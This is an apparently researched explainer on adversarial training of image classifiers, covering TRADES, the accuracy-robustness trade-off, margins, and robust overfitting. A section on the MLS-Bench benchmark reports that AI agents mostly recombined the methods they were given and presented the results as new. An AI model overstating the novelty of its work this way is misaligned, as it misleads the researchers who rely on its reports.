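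The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. Under AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues failed on 55.96% of images. It misclassified 12.86% even without any alteration, and the remaining 43.10% was boundary error, so most of its failures were on images that it classified correctly when unaltered.

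Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

L(x, y) + β × max over permitted δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two such lists differ. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly. The second trains it to give stable answers, whether or not they are correct, so it does not use the label. The attack now searches for the permitted change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image. A larger β makes the network more stable but less accurate on clean images.

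Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy on a test where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with around 2,000 submissions, and it has kept its advantage under stronger attacks. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) compared TRADES with training on PGD examples alone, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. TRADES had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (48.72% versus 43.77%) but slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images (82.40% versus 83.92%).

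### Must robustness cost accuracy?

TRADES lets the trainer choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness, but it does not explain why the trade-off exists. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off may be a property of the data, in which case no training method could remove it. They proved that this is possible by constructing a classification task with such a trade-off.

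Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. In an example with 10,000 weak features, each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only slightly more than half the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

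An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature, but can move the average of the weak ones from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of the classifier that averages the weak features then drops from over 99% to under 1%.

A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. If an input labelled +1 has a strong feature of +1, the attack makes its weak features look like those of class −1. The attacked input then resembles the 5% of natural class −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must answer −1 on at least four fifths of those natural inputs, so it must also answer −1, wrongly, on at least four fifths of the attacked ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved that 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy in this task, and 96% allows at most 76%. Using only the strong feature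 gives 95% on both. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

In experiments on real images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered test images when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy. This fits the explanation that robust training is a useful constraint when data are scarce, but with more data it stops the network from using weak features that would have helped. Mixing clean images into the training batches did not remove the drop in accuracy, so leaving them out is not the cause.

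The main objection is that the attack in the constructed task changes the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that such inputs are not proper adversarial examples. With 10,000 weak features, a typical attacked input is over three million times as likely to come from the other class as from its original one, so even an ideal classifier would change its answer. A toy example from Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness. They divided a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels, so an attack can move any point into the opposite class. The perfectly accurate classifier then has an adversarial error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack.

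A change of 8/255, a usual limit for photographs, does not turn a cat into a truck. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports finding no close pairs of images from different classes in the test sets examined. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those sets should therefore be possible, and the paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is "not intrinsic". This seems right, but it shows only that such a classifier exists. Training still has to find it with a limited network and limited data.

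Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, restricted the attacker. Their "sensible" adversary may not push an input across the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean inputs. They proved that the Bayes classifier is also the most robust classifier against this adversary, so there is no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness under this restriction.

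One of Kim and Wang's examples shows what the restriction prevents. Points are spread evenly over a square, with one class in the left half and the other in the right. Attacks will cause errors near the border on one side or the other, so if the right-hand class is more common, ordinary robust training moves the boundary left by ε and misclassifies points from the rarer class. If 60% of points are on the right and ε is 0.1, this lowers clean accuracy by 8 percentage points. But Kim and Wang accept that changes of class cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where no such change is visible. They also blame limited network capacity. Their own method, which has to estimate the Bayes boundary during training, kept clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90%, which is better than the 87.3% of 2017 but still lower than with ordinary training.

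### Using clean training to help

Adversarial training may lose accuracy partly because it fails to learn some useful features, which an ordinarily trained network might supply. Zhou and Pei suggest how this could happen. Suppose most images of a class show two telltale features, and the rest show only one or the other. Ordinary training learns both features. Adversarial training learns one, which is enough for most images, but tends not to learn the other, because a newly learned feature is at first easy to attack and using it raises the adversarial error on images the network already handles. The network therefore does badly on images that show only the second feature. Their analysis rests on an idealised model of the data, so the mechanism is plausible rather than demonstrated.

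Earlier attempts to use a clean network as a teacher, replacing the usual labels with its predictions, had given contradictory results. Zhou and Pei reran five such methods on two networks. All five raised robust accuracy under PGD on a large network but lowered it on ResNet-18. They suggest that the clean network's predictions are good targets but too hard for a small network to learn.

To make them easier, they start adversarial training from the clean network's weights and soften its predictions, so that the probabilities are less extreme. A second term, weighted by β, keeps the outputs on clean and attacked images close together, as in TRADES. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

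| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD examples only | 83.92% | 43.77% |
| TRADES | 82.40% | 48.72% |
| Clean-network guidance, β = 0 | 86.54% | 50.01% |
| Clean-network guidance, β = 6 | 83.45% | 51.87% |

With β = 0, the method beats both older ones on both measures, so at least part of the accuracy lost with the older methods was avoidable. The guidance contributes less than the table suggests. When Zhou and Pei removed the clean network's predictions from the β = 6 version, clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points and robust accuracy under PGD by about 1.5. The method reduces the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness but does not eliminate it. Raising β from 0 to 6 still lowers clean accuracy by three points and raises robustness by two.

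### AI agents and the search for a better procedure

The training objective takes little code to change but has a large effect, so it is a natural test of whether AI systems can do machine-learning research. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes it as one of 140 tasks in which AI agents try to improve on published methods. The agents could rewrite the loss and the attack used in training, but not the data, the network, the optimiser or the evaluation attacks. They had working code for PGD training, TRADES and two later methods, and could run at most three tests before submitting. The evaluation covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

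Expert reviewers judged the submission from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the most distinctive of the five. Its attack raises the usual loss and also narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. Its training loss then gives images on which the network is unsure or wrong up to about three times as much weight as those it classifies confidently. The submission from Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus builds on TRADES. It adds a loss on the attacked images and gives more weight to those on which the network has little confidence in the correct class. It did worst of the five on MNIST but best on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The reviewers thought the weighting helped on the harder CIFAR datasets but destabilised training on MNIST.

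Both procedures are recognisable variations on what the agents had been given. Lyu and colleagues found the same across the benchmark, where agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they saw and presented the result as new. On each measure, the weakest published method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50. Over the eight tasks on attacks, robustness and privacy, the best human methods averaged 45.6 and the best agent, GPT-5.4, averaged 39.4. Newer models have since replaced all five tested, so these scores apply to agents of early 2026.

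## Why adversarial error can fall after clean error has stopped falling

Developers usually stop training once validation error stops improving. With adversarial training, they have two validation errors to track, clean and adversarial, which can level off at different times. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this in 2014, in the digit experiments that introduced FGSM training.

### The MNIST experiment

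Goodfellow and colleagues began with a maxout network with 240 units per layer, where each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. Training on the mix of clean and FGSM losses lowered its clean test error to 0.84%, but its adversarial error did not reach zero even on attacked versions of digits it had trained on many times.

The first of two changes was a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer. Under ordinary training, the extra units made the network overfit slightly, and its clean test error was 1.14%.

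The second change was to the stopping rule. The original maxout network stopped training when its clean validation error had not improved for 100 epochs. With adversarial training, the clean validation error levelled off and then improved only very slowly, but the adversarial validation error did not level off. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the adversarial validation error to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on all 60,000 images.

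They did this five times with different random seeds. Four runs had a clean test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. That was the best published figure for methods that don't use the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%. Error on test digits altered by FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still high, at 81.4%.

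There is little evidence that adversarial validation error kept falling after clean validation error flattened. Goodfellow and colleagues report this in one sentence, without curves, so the size and duration of the further fall are unknown. The clean error that flattened was measured on validation images, so the network may still have been improving on its clean training images at that point.

Clean error also had little room left to fall. The difference between 0.84% and 0.782% is about six of the 10,000 test images. Adversarial error could fall much further because about 17 of its 17.9 percentage points were boundary error, which training can reduce without changing clean error.

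### Margins in a linear classifier

Logistic regression shows why the two errors can separate, because the worst attack on it has an exact formula. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. Let the margin of an image be y(w·x + b), which is the score counted as positive when it is on the correct side. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁. This gives two conditions:

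- The classifier is right about the unaltered image if the margin is above 0.
- It is right about every permitted alteration if the margin is above ε‖w‖₁.

Clean training error reaches zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. Adversarial training error reaches zero only once the network also classifies the attacked versions of those images correctly. Between those two points, training can keep lowering adversarial error while clean error stays at zero.

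The two-pixel classifier has no constant b, and its image (0.8, 0.2) has the label +1. With ε = 0.5, three choices of weights give the following:

| Weights | Margin | Most the attack can subtract | Score under attack | Clean loss | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.7 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| (10, 20) | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0.000006 | 3.05 |

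Clean error is zero in all three rows. Moving the weights from (1, 2) to (2, 0.5) changes none of the classifier's answers on clean images, but it increases the margin and reduces the total weight that the attacker can exploit. Together, these changes raise the attacked score from −0.3 to 0.45, so the attack now fails.

The last row multiplies the original weights by ten. Clean loss drops to almost zero, but the attack works as well as before and the loss under attack is higher. A very low clean loss therefore doesn't show that a model is robust. Robustness depends on the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary in the ℓ∞ norm. This distance must exceed 0.5 for the attack to fail, and it is 0.4 in the first and last rows and 0.68 in the middle one.

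For this classifier, adversarial training minimises log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)). This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the adversarial penalty sits inside the logarithm, so it fades once the classifier is confidently right about the attacked images, whereas the weight decay penalty never fades. In their MNIST networks, a weight decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left training stuck at more than 5% error, but adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. They added that the adversarial penalty may never fade if the model cannot fit the data well enough, in which case adversarial training only makes the underfitting worse.

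A deep network has no single weight vector, but its clean training error can likewise reach zero well before its adversarial training error does.

### Why the training signal does not run out

Adversarial error can still fall, but lowering it requires a gradient large enough to keep changing the network's weights. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero.

Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, trained MNIST networks on FGSM examples alone, with a perturbation limit of 0.08. Clean training error still fell to zero. In networks with two layers of 800 units, this took about 50 of the 150 training epochs for ReLU and logistic units, and longer for tanh units.

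Nøkland split the weight gradient into the part that ordinary training would produce and a remainder, the adversarial gradient. Because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient with respect to the image, the adversarial gradient does not vanish as the clean loss nears zero, unless the image gradient is exactly zero. At weights (10, 20), the slopes of the loss with respect to the two pixels are only about −0.00006 and −0.00012. Both signs are still −1, so the attack subtracts the full 0.5 from each pixel, and the network trains on an image with a loss of 3.05.

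Nøkland also offered a geometric explanation. A decision boundary can pass arbitrarily close to a training image that the network classifies correctly with almost no loss. The attack moves the image roughly towards the nearest boundary, and training on the result pushes that boundary back. The next time the image comes up, the nearest boundary may lie in another direction, and training pushes that one back too, until the margins in different directions balance. Nøkland acknowledged that this explanation is speculative, but it fits the linear arithmetic. Random noise, by contrast, would push in every direction at once and use up capacity where the margin is already wide.

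Adversarial training did improve robustness, cutting error from the 22% of ordinary training to 4% on digits that FGSM had altered, at a limit of 0.25, to fool a separate network. That test is easier than one in which the attack targets the network being tested.

Clean error does not seem to take much longer than usual to level off under adversarial training. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, also updated their networks only on altered images. On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy took about as many epochs to converge as with ordinary training. Clean error can therefore stop falling while the margins still need to widen.

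### Ordinary training past zero error

Ordinary training can also widen margins. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. After training error reaches zero, gradient descent keeps turning the weights towards the classifier whose decision boundary has the largest possible ℓ2 distance to the nearest training image. It does so very slowly, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of the number of updates.

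The two-pixel example has only one image, so that classifier's weights are proportional to the image and point in the direction of (2, 0.5). Ordinary training from (1, 2) would therefore end up robust too. With a step size of 1, ordinary training takes 12 updates to put the attacked image on the correct side, compared with 4 for training on FGSM examples. Clean error is zero throughout both runs.

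*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) showed that when the required distance from the decision boundary is close to the largest possible, ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many updates, while adversarial training needs only polynomially many. In experiments with both methods on a synthetic dataset and on measurements of iris flowers, adversarial training quickly increased this distance until it reached the perturbation limit, then made slower progress. This makes sense because examples that are already safe from the attack contribute less and less to the loss.

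Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, compared how fast adversarial and ordinary training converge for ℓ2 attacks, where both approach the same classifier. When the perturbation limit is close to the largest achievable distance, the error in the weights' direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T updates, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Ignoring constants, the error after a million updates would be 1/1,000 with adversarial training and about 1/14 with ordinary training. These results are for linear classifiers, and the rates are unlikely to carry over exactly to deep networks.

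There is some evidence that the general pattern carries over. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, without any adversarial examples. They kept training long after the networks had fitted their training images, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They then attacked 100 test images for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. They measured robustness as the length of that change divided by the length of the image.

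Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the measure rose by a median of 0.0252, so in a typical combination the attacker needed an extra change of about 2.5% of the image's length. (Training error counted as zero at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because some labels are wrong.) The mean rise was 0.2452, almost ten times the median, so a few combinations must have gained far more than the rest. Most of the total improvement in robustness came after training error had reached zero. Clean test accuracy moved much less, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, and it fell in three of the 21 cases.

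Papyan and colleagues linked the gain to a change in the last layer before the output. As training continued, that layer's representations of images from the same class clustered around their average, and the class averages spread out until they were equally far apart, which left more room around each class. However, the learning rate also dropped by a factor of ten twice during each run, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those drops from that of longer training.

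Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported a much larger effect. They called it delayed robustness, a name that draws on "grokking", in which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has reached 100%. They trained a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and attacked it with PGD as it trained. Clean accuracy had already converged when robust accuracy on test images began to rise, after about 10,000 updates. By 200,000 updates, robust accuracy had almost caught up. They saw similar delays with other networks and datasets. Adding batch normalisation, a layer in most modern image classifiers that rescales the network's internal signals, removed or greatly delayed the effect.

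This result is suspiciously strong for ordinary training, because the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had an adversarial error of 100%. The most likely problem is gradient masking, specifically the form that Croce and Hein traced to rounding in a very confident network. Long training without weight decay tends to make networks very confident, and Humayun and colleagues used no weight decay for most of their networks.

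*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) measured how much vanishing gradients inflated robust accuracy in a small, conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Correcting for them lowered robust accuracy under FGSM by 4.48 percentage points when the network was trained with weight decay and by 8.71 points when it was not. Under PGD, accuracy fell by only 0.19 and 0.87 points. Masking of that size could not explain delayed robustness, but it may be much worse after 200,000 updates. Repeating the attack after dividing the scores by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, would show how much of the rise in robust accuracy is real.

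### Inferring capacity from error curves

If adversarial error is still falling after clean error has flattened, the network has not finished fitting the attacked images. Adversarial error can fall for a long time even in a network with ample capacity, because margins take time to grow, so a falling curve is not enough to conclude that robust classification needs a larger network.

The level at which adversarial training error settles is more informative. Validation error is not a substitute, because it also depends on how well the network generalises and can rise while training error falls.

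If the error on attacked training images settles near zero, the network is large enough to fit them, at least for the attack used (FGSM is a weak test of this). In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its robust accuracy on the training data reached almost 100% under ten-step PGD, so it had enough capacity to fit those images.

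An error that settles well above zero is harder to interpret. The data could be the cause, because if two images with different labels were less than 2ε apart, an attack could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could get both right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* rules this out for the standard datasets. In the ℓ∞ norm, the closest pair of training images with different labels is 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10. Both distances exceed 2ε, which is 0.5 on MNIST at the 2014 limit of 0.25 and about 0.063 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Some function would therefore have had zero adversarial training error in the 2014 experiment.

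Another possible cause is that the model cannot represent such a function. Li and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the adversarial loss can get arbitrarily close to zero if the perturbation limit is below the largest distance that any linear classifier can achieve. If the limit is above that distance, the loss settles at a positive value and further training doesn't help.

For the two-pixel classifier, the largest distance is 0.8. With a limit of 0.8 or more, an attacker can turn the image (0.8, 0.2) into (0, 0), which scores zero whatever the weights are. No amount of training will fix this, but a slightly richer model that adds a constant b to the score can get this image right.

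Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training image and also give different outputs for different images, but a deep network with enough hidden units can. They relied on the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer can approximate essentially any function if the layer is wide enough. The theorem does not specify how wide the layer must be or guarantee that training will find the right weights.

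Training can fail even when the network has enough capacity, and the failure can look like a lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so the network had to memorise every image and its perturbed versions. Training on PGD examples alone failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training data with the same network and the same kind of random labels.

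The difference lay in the optimisation. TRADES has a separate loss on clean images, and the network memorised those images first. In the first 25 epochs, training accuracy started to rise on clean images but not on attacked ones. With PGD examples alone, the weight gradients changed abruptly from one update to the next. Starting with the clean loss and gradually shifting the emphasis to the loss on attacked images solved this problem, but changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation limit did not.

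Random labels are an extreme case, and the two methods perform similarly on true labels, but the experiment shows that a high plateau can result from the training method rather than the size of the network. A researcher can find out which is responsible by enlarging the network and changing the method one at a time.

Goodfellow and colleagues did roughly the first of these. They wrote that their two changes fixed the failure to reach zero adversarial error on the training data, which suggests that 240 units per layer had been too few. But they also changed the stopping rule and gave no figures for adversarial training error before or after, so longer training may explain part of the improvement. Their clean test errors are better evidence that adversarial training uses extra capacity. Going from 240 to 1,600 units per layer raised clean error from 0.94% to 1.14% under ordinary training, but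 under adversarial training with the new stopping rule, clean error fell from 0.84% to 0.782%.

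## Why longer training can make robustness worse

On most image datasets, adversarial training for as long as possible makes robustness worse, even though adversarial error can keep falling after clean error has levelled off. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) kept training past the point of greatest robustness and found that adversarial error rose on test images while it was still falling on training images. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, test error usually stays flat or improves slowly even after a network has fitted all its training images, so developers are used to training for as long as they can.

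### The learning curves

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide 28-layer ResNet, training it for 200 epochs on ten-step PGD examples with perturbations limited to 8/255. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Adversarial test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, just after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though adversarial training error kept falling.

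Clean test error fell from 13.9% when the network was most robust to 13.4% at the end of training, so a developer who tracked only clean error would have kept the final, less robust version.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Below, "best" is the version with the lowest adversarial test error, and "final" is an average over the last five epochs.

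| Dataset and limit | Adversarial test error, best | Adversarial test error, final | Rise (points) | Clean test error, best version | Clean test error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% | 11.0% |
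| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 (limit stated inconsistently) | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% | 63.2% |

The ImageNet rows need some caution. Rice and colleagues started with robust models that another group had released and trained them further. In the ℓ∞ case, adversarial test error fell from 66.4% to 62.7% and then rose substantially, with large swings between epochs. Clean error also rose by 13.5 points, so this looks like a more general breakdown than the one on CIFAR-10, where only robustness got worse.

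### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out data. The results in the "best" column above look slightly better than they should because Rice and colleagues chose those versions by their test error. To measure the effect, they held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a version of a smaller network, ResNet-18. The version they chose had an adversarial test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set, so a small validation set is enough for choosing when to stop.

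Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with plain PGD training. Zhang and colleagues had reported an adversarial test error of 43.4% for TRADES, which researchers saw as a large improvement on PGD training. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from plain PGD training just by stopping early.

TRADES already used early stopping. Its public code ends training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut in learning rate. When Rice and colleagues reran it for 100 epochs, the best version came just after that cut. On a 200-epoch schedule, its adversarial test error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training came from stopping early.

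PGD training and TRADES also performed similarly on a large network under a stronger attack, AutoAttack. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares the best versions of a wide 34-layer ResNet and reports robust accuracy of 52.60% for PGD training and 53.08% for TRADES. In Zhou and Pei's comparison on ResNet-18, however, TRADES was almost five points ahead, so the two methods may not be this close for every network and training set-up.

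### The learning rate and the attack

The sudden cut in the learning rate seemed a likely cause because the rise began so soon after it. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10, including one that lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs. None prevented robust overfitting, and the best version from each was less robust than the best version from the sudden cut. With a cyclic schedule, in which the rate rises and then falls back to zero, the best version came near the end of training. But extending that schedule from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the final versions worse.

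On SVHN, adversarial test error started to rise before any cut in the learning rate. SVHN training began at a rate of 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reached only after its first cut. This suggests that a low rate matters more than a sudden drop, presumably because small updates let the network fit details of individual images, and larger updates keep disrupting that fit.

Robust overfitting also occurs without PGD training, so PGD is not the cause. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a random start and a step of 7/255, small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting. The network's adversarial test error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% over 200 epochs. A 50-epoch run with a cyclic schedule ended at 53.22%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. Fast training schedules can therefore avoid robust overfitting by ending before it begins,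 but the number of epochs has to be right.

### Standard remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues then tested whether the usual remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the following, using the best setting they found:

- penalties on the size of the weights, in either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm
- cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image
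- mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels
- 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs, for which an ordinary classifier supplied the labels

| Remedy | Adversarial test error, best | Adversarial test error, final | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
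| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 |

(The rise for the ℓ2 penalty is the difference between the two error columns, because the paper misprints it. An appendix gives a final error of 51.4% for that penalty but also gives the rise as 8.8 points, which only fits 55.2%.)

No remedy gave a lower final error than early stopping. Strong penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but only by raising both. Mixup partly stopped the rise in robust test error, but its final clean test error was 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping.

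Only the extra data clearly helped when combined with early stopping, lowering adversarial test error to 40.2%. The 6.9-point rise in that row is mostly noise, because test error varied by almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, with no strong upward trend, even after training error had settled. The developer therefore still has to choose a good saved version of the network.

### Memorising hard examples

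One explanation is that the network eventually memorises training images from which it can learn nothing general. Dong and colleagues attributed the problem to the labels, which normally assign 100% probability to one class. If a cat image looks a little like a dog, the network may be unable to stay fully confident in "cat" under every permitted change, so the label is too certain even if it is correct. On this view, robustness starts to fall when the network memorises such labels.

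Two findings fit the hypothesis that memorisation causes the loss of robustness, but neither shows that it does. Robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit was small. Two different networks also tended to have high adversarial losses on the same training images, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the data.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and fall on test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed.

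A linear classifier shows why attacks affect hard images more. Suppose a hard image has a margin of 1, an easy one has a margin of 4, and the attack lowers both by 1. With the logistic function, the classifier's probability for the wrong class rises from 27% to 50% for the hard image, but only from 1.8% to 4.7% for the easy one. These probabilities scale the weight gradient, so hard images have much more influence on training once the attack is added.

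Lee and colleagues tested whether the network was memorising by training one network on the full dataset and another without the 5,000 hardest images. Under attack, the first classified up to 100% of those images correctly and the second classified 0%. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them. Some of this contrast is expected because the researchers picked images that networks tend to get wrong, but 0% is far below the 10% expected from guessing.

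In the most important test, removing the hardest 10,000 images, a fifth of the training data, raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, whereas removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.71%. But the gain was small, clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%, and removing more than about a fifth of the images made robustness decline again. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the hard images and soften their labels, more so for harder images.

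Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory that wrong labels are the main cause of robust overfitting. When they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy stayed about the same. The correct labels on those images were apparently no more useful than random ones. If the theory were right, adding thousands of wrong labels should have made the overfitting visibly worse.

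Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proved that memorisation can produce the whole pattern in a simplified setting. Each image has one patch that carries a signal about its class, and its other patches contain only random noise. The attacker can cancel almost all of the signal but cannot change the noise. A two-layer network then learns in stages:

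1. It learns the signal, until the signal is strong enough to classify clean images.
2. The attacked images contain so little signal that learning it further hardly lowers the loss, and progress on the signal almost stops.
3. The network lowers the loss by fitting the noise in each training image, which the attack leaves intact.

The trained network makes almost no errors on clean test images or attacked training images, but it misclassifies at least about half of the attacked test images. In a simulation with 20 training images, it correctly classified all the attacked training images and 98.5% of clean test images, but only 17.5% of attacked test images. This explains how a network can have good clean accuracy but poor robustness. However, the result depends on an attacker who doesn't change the noise, which makes the noise unusually safe to memorise, whereas a real attacker can change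 every pixel.

### Losing features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied how networks stop using features shared by more than one class. Wheels, for example, suggest that an image shows either a car or a truck, which helps to rule out the eight other classes in CIFAR-10. But wheels also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car, and the training label sets the probability of "truck" to zero. Early in training this hardly matters because any useful feature lowers the loss. Later, the network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have, even though this makes it less robust on new images.

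To measure this, Wei and colleagues compared which internal features contributed to the scores of different classes on attacked images. Their measure is higher when classes share more features. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at three perturbation limits:

| Limit | Shared-feature measure, best version | Shared-feature measure, last version | Robust test accuracy, best | Robust test accuracy, last |
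|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The explanation also accounts for how robust overfitting varies with the perturbation limit. At 2/255, there was little robust overfitting, and the network kept its shared features. The decline in robustness grew as the limit rose to 8/255, then shrank at higher limits. Wei and colleagues suggest that at very large limits the network never learns many shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

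The evidence is mostly correlational. The measure also fell to 2.1 during catastrophic overfitting, so it may drop whenever a network loses robustness. Somewhat better evidence comes from distillation, in which a second network's predictions partly replace the usual labels. Those predictions can give "truck" some probability when the image shows a car. Networks trained this way kept most of their shared features, and their robust overfitting was much milder. But such labels should also reduce memorisation, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

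### Sharp minima and weight perturbation

Other researchers have focused on whether training ends at a sharp or flat minimum of the loss. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and flat if the loss barely changes. A network at a sharp minimum depends on finely tuned weights, which may suit the training images but not new ones.

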